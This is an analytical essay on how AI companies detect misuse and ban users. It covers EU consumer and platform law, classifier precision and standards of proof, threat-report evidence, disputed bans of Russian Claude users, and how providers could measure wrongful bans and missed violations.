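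To be an online platform, a service must also make users' information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Private chats don't meet this test. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that most custom versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls GPTs, do meet it, because their makers can publish them for any registered user to find. They think conversations shared through a link currently don't meet it, because ChatGPT has no public directory of them.

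Suppose OpenAI bans two users, one for publishing a GPT that gives instructions for picking locks and the other for asking for the same instructions in a private chat. The first could demand an internal appeal and take the dispute to an independent body, while the second might have neither right. The distinction makes sense in a law about public content, but the second user arguably needs outside review more, because nobody else can see the private conversation and object to a mistaken ban.

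The companies describe the DSA's scope differently. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT search, GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the Sora video generator. Anthropic reports only on unspecified "aspects" of Claude.ai. Search seems to be one, since Anthropic describes how it and its search provider act against harmful web addresses.

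OpenAI's scope looks much broader because it includes the ordinary chat interface. But OpenAI says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 and does not specify which, so it has not conceded that a user banned over a private chat has a legal right to appeal. OpenAI does accept appeals from such users under its own terms, but it could change those terms.

### What the ChatGPT designation leaves open

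On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI must meet the additional obligations within four months of notification, by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

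It is not clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's view that ChatGPT is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University wrote that the Commission might apply the DSA to the search features alone or to the whole service. In PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, OpenAI describes only "ChatGPT search" as a search service.

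The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, drawing on reporting by Politico, illustrates the narrow reading. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for. The Commission had not yet published its full decision when the article appeared. The article also suggests that calling ChatGPT a platform would have been awkward because it could have implied that the model's answers are other people's content, which OpenAI hosts and is not liable for. American courts face much the same question under Section 230.

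Earlier designations somewhat support the narrow reading. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of its public Channels feature, but excluded private messaging from the DSA (Lacourt, 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). The comparison is imperfect because WhatsApp carries messages between people, while ChatGPT writes its own replies. Vermeulen and Lemoine see an argument for a broader reading, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", which may include the chat function.

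Even the broadest reading of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) would not give a user banned over a private chat a right to appeal. Articles 20 and 21 bind online platforms, which distribute users' content to the public, and designating a service as a search engine does not make its private chats public. It is also unclear whether the DSA treats search engines as hosting services, which have a duty to give reasons. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it does, but acknowledge that scholars disagree.

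The designation could still reduce mistaken bans over time. OpenAI will have to assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and non-discrimination, and how its moderation systems and enforcement of its terms affect those risks. If its classifiers wrongly flagged people who write about Islam far more often than other users, the assessment should cover this and OpenAI would have to reduce it. That would help future users more than someone who has already lost an account.

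### Unfair terms and automated decisions

European consumer and data protection law applies whether or not ChatGPT counts as a host, a platform or a search engine, so it may be more useful to someone banned over a private chat.

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include those that give a business the exclusive right to interpret the contract, or let it end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice except on serious grounds. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains similar rules. A term that lets a company ban European consumers without notice whenever it "believes" they broke the rules would be vulnerable under these laws. But a credible suspicion that someone was planning an attack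 would surely be a serious ground.

In 2024, an Amsterdam court applied the directive to a social media account. X had made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher and paying subscriber, harder to find without properly explaining why. The court held that X had breached its contract and the DSA, and could not rely on a term that let it restrict the paid service at will. Losing a paid AI account is a more severe restriction than the one X placed on Mekić.

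These consumer protections do not help everyone, because OpenAI has separate terms for Europeans who use its consumer services for business. Under those terms, California law applies, disputes go to the San Francisco courts, and OpenAI's liability is capped at 12 months' payments or $100. A freelance translator who uses ChatGPT for work could therefore have fewer rights than someone who uses it to plan holidays, despite having more to lose.

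Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also protects individuals at work. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. The person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction but kept these safeguards.

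Article 22 can still apply to a decision that a human has reviewed. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic role. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI company's ban could count as automated if its reviewers approve almost every flag.

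The user must also show a significant effect. Uber's drivers had lost a source of income, and a freelancer who depends on ChatGPT could make a similar argument, though someone who uses it for recipes probably could not. Since OpenAI does not promise human review, a European freelancer banned without such a review would have a good case for demanding one.

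## From automated flag to finding of misuse

Human review matters even if a provider's software is very accurate, because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, and 1 in 10,000 of them misuses the service over a year. Its classifier catches 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 9,500 misusers and about 100,000 innocent users. Precision, the share of flagged users who are misusers, is about 9%, so if the provider banned everyone it flagged, more than 90% of the bans would be wrong.

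The general formula is:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate of misuse, d is the share of misusers the classifier catches, and f is the false positive rate. Even a tiny f produces many mistakes when it applies to almost 100 million people.

If human reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases and clear 95% of the false ones, 8,550 misusers and about 5,000 innocent users remain flagged, and precision rises to about 63%. The provider misses 1,450 misusers, including 950 whom the reviewers clear by mistake.

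These numbers are only illustrative, since providers publish little about their real error rates. The table shows what happens if only the base rate changes.

| Users who misuse the service | Precision of flags | Precision after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 15% |

The same software and reviewers could therefore work well against spam and badly against attempts to build a bioweapon, which are presumably much rarer.

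The example also assumes that 0.1% is each user's risk of a false flag for the whole year. If it were instead the risk per conversation, and the errors were independent, someone with 500 conversations a year would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Reviewers might trust the software too much. If they cleared only half of the innocent users it flagged, precision after review would fall from 63% to about 15%.

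### How sure a provider should be

Providers could borrow their standards of proof from the law. American police need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts and not just a hunch, to stop someone briefly on the street. In most civil lawsuits, a claim must be "more likely than not" true, which means a probability above 50%. American states need "clear and convincing" evidence before they commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. That standard requires a claim to be highly probable, and though courts don't attach a number to it, 75% is a common rough translation.

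The right standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a wrongful penalty does W units of harm and letting a misuser carry on does M, the penalty is worth imposing when the probability of misuse exceeds W ÷ (W + M). If a wrongful ban is three times as bad as failing to catch a student cheating on an essay, the provider should be at least 75% sure. If failing to catch someone who is growing a pathogen is nine times as bad as a wrongful suspension, 10% is enough.

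Reasonable suspicion should be enough for a warning, which does little harm to an innocent user if it has no further consequences. But a warning may count toward a later ban. OpenAI's DSA report for 2024 described an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and can disable access after repeated misuse. If only 9% of flags are correct, most unreviewed warnings go to innocent people, so a provider shouldn't treat them as proven violations when it considers a ban.

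A provider should normally suspend a user only if misuse is more likely than not. Reasonable suspicion can be enough in an emergency, such as the case of the pathogen and the railway station.

A ban should require clear and convincing evidence if the user has much to lose. The 13,550 users left after review in the example meet the lower standard of "more likely than not" on average, but banning them all would punish about 5,000 innocent people. The evidence will be stronger against some than others, so the provider can ban those whose guilt is plain and ask the rest to explain themselves. This will leave some misusers on the service for longer. For a free account opened yesterday and used only to produce thousands of near-identical adverts, "more likely than not" seems enough, because the user would lose almost nothing if the ban were a mistake.

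Referral to the police is harder to place on this scale because it can't be undone. Clear and convincing evidence is a sensible requirement for reporting a past crime, but a provider may have to report an imminent threat to life when it is less than 50% sure.

Extra evidence can move a case from one standard to the next. After review, the odds in the example are about 1.7 to 1 that a suspect is a misuser. Suppose investigators then find something ten times as common among misusers as among innocent users. The odds rise to 17 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

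### How providers investigate

The multiplication works only if the new evidence is independent of the old. A novelist's tenth flag adds almost nothing to the first, because the same book set off both. A pattern over time is much stronger evidence when its parts point to misuse for separate reasons, as when a user asks about a security guard's shifts, then looks up the guard's home address, then asks how to disable a particular alarm.

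Links between accounts vary in strength in the same way. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Few innocent users could share an email address with a criminal. A VPN, a language or a pattern of working hours is much weaker evidence because millions of people share it.

Providers keep their most thorough investigations for serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, "where the evidence allows", who the user is. Anthropic bans the accounts even if it can't identify the user. That seems right, since someone who breaks into a ministry's email should lose access whether or not they work for a government.

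Most suspected users go through a simpler process. OpenAI reported that in 2024 trained staff "typically" identified violations that could lead to termination through manual review, and internal experts checked their work. Its investigators searched for particular harms, such as scams.

Providers also have more detail about some cases than others. When Anthropic studied the techniques of hackers it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, it limited the study to 832 accounts that it had enough detail to assess thoroughly. The other bans may still have been sound, because it takes less evidence to show that someone was hacking than to reconstruct how they did it.

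### What threat reports let outsiders check

Both companies publish threat reports about some of the users they ban. The best evidence in these reports comes from outside the chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that investigators linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One user had asked for seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts. Outsiders can look at the screenshots or search for the posts, but they can't confirm that ChatGPT wrote the posts because only OpenAI holds the conversation.

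A user's own words can be strong evidence too. OpenAI banned a group that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, and at least one user had given "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice. The scammers' messages also suggested that they were making thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify.

Investigators can sometimes check what a user writes against outside evidence. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. Weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and the report mentioned a new hashtag. OpenAI found that hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, in posts that hardly anyone had viewed, so a novelist or a fantasist would have been unlikely to know about them.

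The evidence is thinner in the case OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook". Users had ChatGPT draft emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, and asked where federal offices were. One user also asked for help installing face-swapping software. OpenAI acknowledged some requests resembled ordinary recruitment, and it couldn't determine whether anyone had sent the emails. It inferred "a possible intention for adversarial recruitment" partly from an apparently fake consulting firm. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, where the accounts probably originated, so it may have had a simpler ground for banning them. Publicly linking someone to espionage should require much more proof than closing an account over its location.

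OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes cases in which the company itself had a stake. One group of banned users, probably in China, had generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and accounts that were probably fake posted them on X. An American worried about bills might type much the same prompts, so the finding of misuse has to rest on the deception, not the opinion.

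OpenAI tied a second group of banned users to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of the accounts seemed to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI relied on how they behaved. Some had reposted a post that one of the banned users had generated, and accounts from both campaigns had quoted the same tweet within a few hours. X appears to have suspended the accounts independently, which supports the view that they were fake but doesn't identify who ran them. OpenAI said it could not establish the operators' exact affiliation. When a company accuses its critics of running a covert campaign, someone outside the company should ideally see the full evidence.

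Independent work by other companies can help corroborate a provider's account. Anthropic described hackers who hijacked hotel wifi to infect guests' devices, and noted that Microsoft had published its own report on the method in July 2026. Microsoft's report makes it more credible that the attacks happened, but it doesn't let an outsider check that the banned accounts belonged to the attackers.

### The privacy cost of looking closely

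In the worked example, staff would read private conversations from about 100,000 innocent users to confirm 8,550 misusers. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and most of the innocent users would never learn that a stranger had read their conversations. If the provider would otherwise ban users on the flag alone, the same review would save about 95,000 of the innocent users from a mistaken ban.

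Reading more of a conversation often helps an innocent user, but it also exposes more of the user's life. A provider can limit the intrusion by hiding the user's name and showing the reviewer only the flagged passage unless that passage is unclear. If the case isn't urgent, the provider can ask the user for an explanation before reading further. Human reading seems justified before a ban or a referral, but hard to justify for a warning about a suspected homework essay.

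Linking accounts also reduces users' privacy. *Цифровое досье вместо паспорта. Как Claude может вычислять россиян* ("A digital dossier instead of a passport: how Claude can identify Russians"; Antipov, 2026) lists what Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect, including IP addresses, device characteristics, browsers and time zones. Staff at MWS AI, a Russian company, suggested to Antipov that Anthropic could also recognise a returning user from details in their chats, such as their job or car. Antipov notes that there is no public confirmation of this.

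### Fiction and security research

A reviewer has to look for facts that distinguish a novelist from an attacker. Invented names and revised chapters point to a novel. A planned attack is more likely if the chat includes a real person's address and a date next week. A user's claim to be writing fiction is weak evidence because an attacker can say the same. A manuscript is weaker evidence than it once was, because a chatbot can produce one in minutes, but chapters that the user wrote before the flag are much better evidence.

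Security researchers can be harder to judge because their work may consist of attacking real systems. Unless the provider has already verified the researcher, the reviewer should ask whether the system's owner agreed to the test. A contract or a call to the owner can confirm this. Professional credentials alone are not enough. Anthropic described one attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

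### Russian passports and Claude

Claude users in Russia began reporting bans on 1 October 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) ("Users of Claude's AI in Russia complain of blocked accounts"). In its letters to them, Anthropic referred to suspicious signals. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so it had grounds to ban anyone who was actually there.

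The complaints in Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) are harder to explain, because they came from Russians living abroad. One man said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa. He uploaded his Russian passport for an identity check and lost his account immediately. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. One of them published a letter in which Anthropic said its systems had detected "a large number of signals" of policy violations and its team had reviewed them, but didn't name a violation.

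Anthropic has not confirmed what caused these bans. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible, and nobody has authenticated the letter. Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country and region and doesn't mention citizenship. Meduza reported that some users with Chinese passports had passed the check, although Claude is unavailable in China too.

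Anthropic may have suspected these users already, though the timing makes the passport look like the cause. In April, Business Today quoted a spokesperson as saying that identity checks applied to a small number of cases where activity looked fraudulent or abusive. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also mentions routine checks, so a check doesn't necessarily mean that the user is a suspect.

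Some of the users may have worked for Russian companies. According to Antipov, Anthropic's regional policy of 12 November bars employees of such companies from using Claude, even when they work abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that the rule dated from the previous year, although Russian media had reported it as new. It could therefore have applied in October.

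A passport shows citizenship, which doesn't violate the published rules, and it is poor evidence of where someone lives now. The man in New Zealand could use his visa and a rental contract to answer a suspicion about his location, and a payslip to answer one about his employer. None of these documents would help him if the "signals" concerned something he had typed.

We can't identify the cause by counting complaints, because Russians who passed the check had little reason to post about it. Ivan Kopylov of MWS AI estimated that fewer than 5% of users in Russia who had to verify their identity succeeded. He relied on industry contacts, social media and surveys of paying users, and left out Russians abroad, the group in dispute. Anthropic could test the suspicion by comparing Russian and other passport holders who live in the same supported country and had similar flags before the check.

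### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft took much more care over one very large customer, the Israel Ministry of Defense. In May 2025, after media reports about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. On 6 August the Guardian reported claims that a military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft then commissioned the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

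The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the content the ministry had stored. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company doesn't access customers' content in this type of investigation. The records contained evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. Such records can show how much a customer stores, but not whether the files are intercepted calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments.

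On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific subscriptions and left the ministry's other services running. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company discussed the decision with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms.

All this took 50 days from the Guardian's article. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to Guardian reporting quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. A faster suspension might have prevented that, but Microsoft would have had to act on claims from a newspaper's sources before checking its own records.

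Microsoft was careful partly because its employees and the public were demanding answers, and it chose the law firm that investigated. Still, the ministry kept its files private and had a chance to answer a specific accusation, while the man in New Zealand says he got no explanation.

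## How often enforcement is wrong

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of its bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses on appeal, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the Russian in New Zealand was a rare exception or one of many people it banned by mistake. The table covers the second half of 2024 (reported in February 2025) to the first half of 2026 (reported in July 2026). The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

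| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate (reversals ÷ appeals) | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

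Bans and appeals both grew about eightfold between the last two periods, but reversals grew 25-fold, so the overturn rate tripled. Anthropic published no explanation with the figures. Its software may have made more mistakes, or its staff may have become more willing to correct them. It may also have begun banning more people based on guesses that a document can disprove, such as guesses about their age or country.

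A broader definition of a ban is a less likely explanation for the rise. Anthropic broadened its description of the count after August 2025, but its January 2026 figures already used the new wording and showed only 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year.

### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

The 42,000 reversals in early 2026 amount to 0.37% of bans. That would be Anthropic's error rate if every wrongly banned user had won an appeal and nobody else had. Anthropic received only about one appeal for every 29 bans. A scammer with spare accounts has little reason to appeal, but many innocent users wouldn't bother either, especially if another chatbot would work just as well. The people who do appeal are probably those with the most to lose, or those most confident they did nothing wrong.

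If the 10.6% overturn rate on appeals instead applied to all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes, nearly 30 times the number Anthropic confirmed. The total depends heavily on how many of the users who never appealed were wrongly banned, so the real number could be far lower or higher.

It could be lower because many bans may hit fraudulent or duplicate accounts, which one person can open by the thousand. Meta (2026), for example, acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. If 10 million of Anthropic's bans hit such accounts and were all correct, and 10.6% of the remaining 1.4 million were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 148,000 users.

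The number could be higher because the staff who decide appeals also make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected half of the valid appeals, then 84,000 of the appealed bans, or 21%, were wrong. At that rate, 11.4 million bans would include 2.4 million mistakes.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on New York Times reporting about Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Because her own efforts failed, an estimate of errors based on successful appeals would have treated her ban as correct.

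Anthropic publishes how many appeals it received, but not how many it has decided. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* mentions users who claimed to have been filling in the appeal form for months without success. If half of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided, the overturn rate among the rest would be 21%. Some reversals may also be of bans from an earlier period, since a user banned in June may win an appeal in July.

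The same article is about Belo, a company that lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once and got them back after 15 hours. The only apparent explanation was a false positive. The case had drawn a lot of publicity by then, and Tom's Hardware could not tell whether that was why Anthropic restored the accounts. Anthropic's totals might count this as one mistake or as more than 60, or omit it if the accounts were restored outside the appeals process.

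Even the 42,000 is not a firm minimum, because staff may restore the account of a guilty user who gives a convincing excuse, or forgive someone who broke a rule without knowing it.

### OpenAI's wrongful suspensions of 5 June 2026

A single technical fault can cause many wrongful suspensions in a few hours. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. It did not give the cause or the number of accounts.

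Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records the updates and their times. OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and acknowledged the wrongful suspensions just under two hours later. At 16:09 it announced that all affected services had recovered. By 20:53 it believed it had emailed everyone affected, but less than half an hour later it was finding more affected people. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, nearly 17 hours after it began investigating.

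OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the affected users itself, restoring their accounts and writing to them, so they did not have to prove their innocence. But any user the search missed had to go through the ordinary appeals process. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student posting as Kanon0917 reported losing an account at 17:53 UTC that day and sending emails for several days without a reply. The account held outlines and data analysis for a research paper. The ban came after OpenAI had announced the recovery, so it is unclear whether the same fault caused it. A support agent then took up the case privately, and the thread doesn't record the outcome.

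An overturn rate could miss an incident like this entirely, because users whose accounts came back automatically had no need to appeal. An annual average could also hide it. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period", though Meta's rate of mistakes was otherwise steady.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no worldwide total of bans or appeals, so outsiders cannot calculate even the rough percentages available for Anthropic. It lists government requests for user data and 126,597 child safety reports for the first half of 2026, and it links to OpenAI's DSA reports, which cover only the EU. The numbers in the 2025 DSA report don't show how many people lost their accounts, because OpenAI counted some warnings as suspensions and, when one piece of content led to several penalties, counted each penalty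 separately.

OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and the possible rate of error, but gives no error rate for account closures. OpenAI reported that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, without stating how many mistakes either version made. It also wrote that human raters periodically check its systems' outputs, so it has at least some of the data it would need to publish an estimate.

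User complaints can't fill this gap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified reports from the wave of bans that November. Closing a shared team account might be a mistake, or a correct response to people sharing logins against the rules.

### Error figures from social media

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a more direct way to estimate mistakes. People re-examine samples of the content Meta has acted against on Facebook and Instagram and label each item as violating or not. A second person may check the label, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta then estimates the precision of its enforcement as a whole, with a 95% confidence range. Because the samples include content whose owners never appealed, this method avoids the main problem with overturn rates.

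Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. By mid-2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta also described the 2025 result more flatteringly, saying it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true, because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. An AI company could likewise report that it had wrongly banned only 0.1% of its users, even if half of its bans were wrong.

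Meta's reports to European regulators imply a lower error rate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first standardised DSA reports from eight platforms, covering the second half of 2025. Meta reported precision of 96% for Facebook's automated moderation and 97% for Instagram's, which implies error rates of 4% and 3%. These are less than half the rate in Meta's other figures. The difference may be because the other figures cover most of Meta's enforcement worldwide, while the European ones cover automated moderation under EU law.

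Meta's estimates show that a company handling billions of items can measure its mistakes. They do not show how often AI companies ban the wrong people, because they mostly concern posts and rely on Meta's own reviewers applying Meta's own rules.

Most other platforms publish only overturn rates, which are often very high. Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). In late 2025, Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of European users' appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates. Procedure also affects these rates. Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court dispute body, sided with users in 59% of the cases it could review, but it also issued over 7,000 default decisions without being able to review the content, according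 to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compared the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints with a disclosed outcome. He calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate. But the shopping site SHEIN's rate was 93.5%, and it's hard to believe that more than nine in ten of all its removals were wrong. Sellers with a good case were probably much more likely to complain.

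YouTube reversed its decision in only 9.6% of complaints. It also imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms reported for manifestly unfounded complaints. A company that receives many unfounded complaints will have a low overturn rate regardless of how accurate its original decisions were.

Maynard found that most of the big social platforms reversed their decisions in 30% to 46% of complaints, while Meta's random samples suggest that only about 10% of its removals were wrong. The comparison is rough because the complaints come only from the EU, but it suggests that overturn rates on social media can be several times higher than the error rate. Anthropic's 10.6% overturn rate may overstate its error rate too. Or its staff may be stricter than Meta's and reject more valid appeals, in which case the real error rate could be higher than 10.6%.

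### The violations that nobody catches

A company that banned nobody would make no wrongful bans, but it would miss violations. AI providers publish even less about missed violations than about wrongful bans. A correct ban can also leave a danger unaddressed. OpenAI had banned the attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada months before the attack, but had not told the police.

A system's recall is the share of real violations that it catches. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues studied, Facebook's automated moderation had 52% recall, so it missed almost half of the violations. Instagram's had 73%, and TikTok's had 94%.

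YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, meaning it caught 0.15% of the content that broke the rules. Both numbers can be true, because if about 1% of content breaks the rules, software that approves everything is 99% accurate and catches nothing. An AI company's claim that its classifier is "99% accurate" would be equally uninformative, because the vast majority of conversations don't break the rules. YouTube may also have reported the figure wrongly, since Trujillo and colleagues found errors and contradictions in the data from every platform they examined.

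Providers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In the earlier example of 100 million users, the classifier flagged 9,500 misusers and about 100,000 innocent people. If the provider required a higher score for a flag, the classifier might instead flag 8,000 misusers and 50,000 innocent people. That would spare about 33 innocent people for each additional misuser missed. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how much harm the missed misusers could do, as does the standard of proof.

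Meta made this kind of trade-off in January 2025, when it ended proactive enforcement of all but its most serious policies. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the next, and that removals of hateful content reached their lowest level since 2018. Meta claimed that it made far fewer mistakes, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that users appealed less and that Meta restored less content. But violent content and harassment increased, according to Engadget. Nobody ran the two policies side by side, so some of that increase could have had other causes.

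Better software can reduce both kinds of error at once. Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts claimed in July 2026 that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. This is Meta's own comparison, but some of its published data fit the claim. Meta credits large language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual content on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. Precision did not fall over roughly the same period.

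AI companies have a financial reason to tolerate some missed violations. Anthropic warned investors that tighter restrictions on customers who break its rules could slow its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). A provider that reported only its wrongful bans could improve both its record and its income by looking less hard for misuse, so it should measure missed violations as well.

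### How a provider could measure both errors

The best way to measure wrongful bans is to do a blind second review of a random sample of bans. People who did not make the original decisions would receive a mixture of banned accounts and accounts that staff had cleared. Every trace of the outcome would be removed, because reviewers might otherwise assume that a banned user did something wrong. Two reviewers would judge each account separately, and a third would break ties.

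The sample need not be large. If reviewers checked 2,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans and found that 10% were mistakes, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points, so the true total would probably be between 990,000 and 1.29 million. If they found that 0.4% were mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 0.2% and 0.8%. Either result would be enough to tell whether the number of mistaken bans was nearer to 42,000 or to 1.2 million. If two people each spent half an hour on each sampled account, the review would take 2,000 hours, or about a year for one employee.

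Reviewers' mistakes could distort the result, especially if wrongful bans are rare. If 1% of bans are wrong and reviewers misjudge 5% of both correct and wrongful bans, they would report that 5.9% of bans were wrong. To correct for this, the provider could include test accounts for which it already knows the correct answer. Reviewers' standards can also shift over time. In 2025, Meta attributed much of an apparent rise in nudity, violence and bullying on its platforms to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

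Reviewers who see only the chat may repeat the original mistake. The provider should therefore pick some users from the sample at random, including people who never appealed, ask them to explain what they were doing, and offer to restore their accounts if the ban was wrong. Not everyone will answer, but the replies would help show whether users who don't appeal mostly broke the rules or just gave up.

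Auditors also have to decide what counts as a mistake. If hackers put the forbidden material in Rodney's accounts, Meta was right to lock the accounts but wrong to treat her as the culprit. An audit that recorded only "violation" or "no violation" would not capture that distinction.

Missed violations are harder to measure because misuse is rare. In the earlier example, only about 1 in 200,000 unflagged users is a misuser, so a random sample of 2,000 unflagged accounts would have about a 1% chance of including one. If reviewers found none, as many as 0.15% of unflagged users could still be misusers, or about 150,000 out of 100 million.

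The provider can get a more precise estimate from the same effort by taking most of the sample from accounts the software scored just below the threshold for a flag, then adjusting for their share of all accounts. The sample still needs some accounts with low scores, in case the software misses a whole type of misuse. Reviewers will be reading the private conversations of people nobody suspects, so the sample should be small and names should be hidden. Staff can also open test accounts, imitate known kinds of misuse and count how many attempts the system catches. These tests expose no real user's conversations, but they can't reveal methods the staff haven't thought of.

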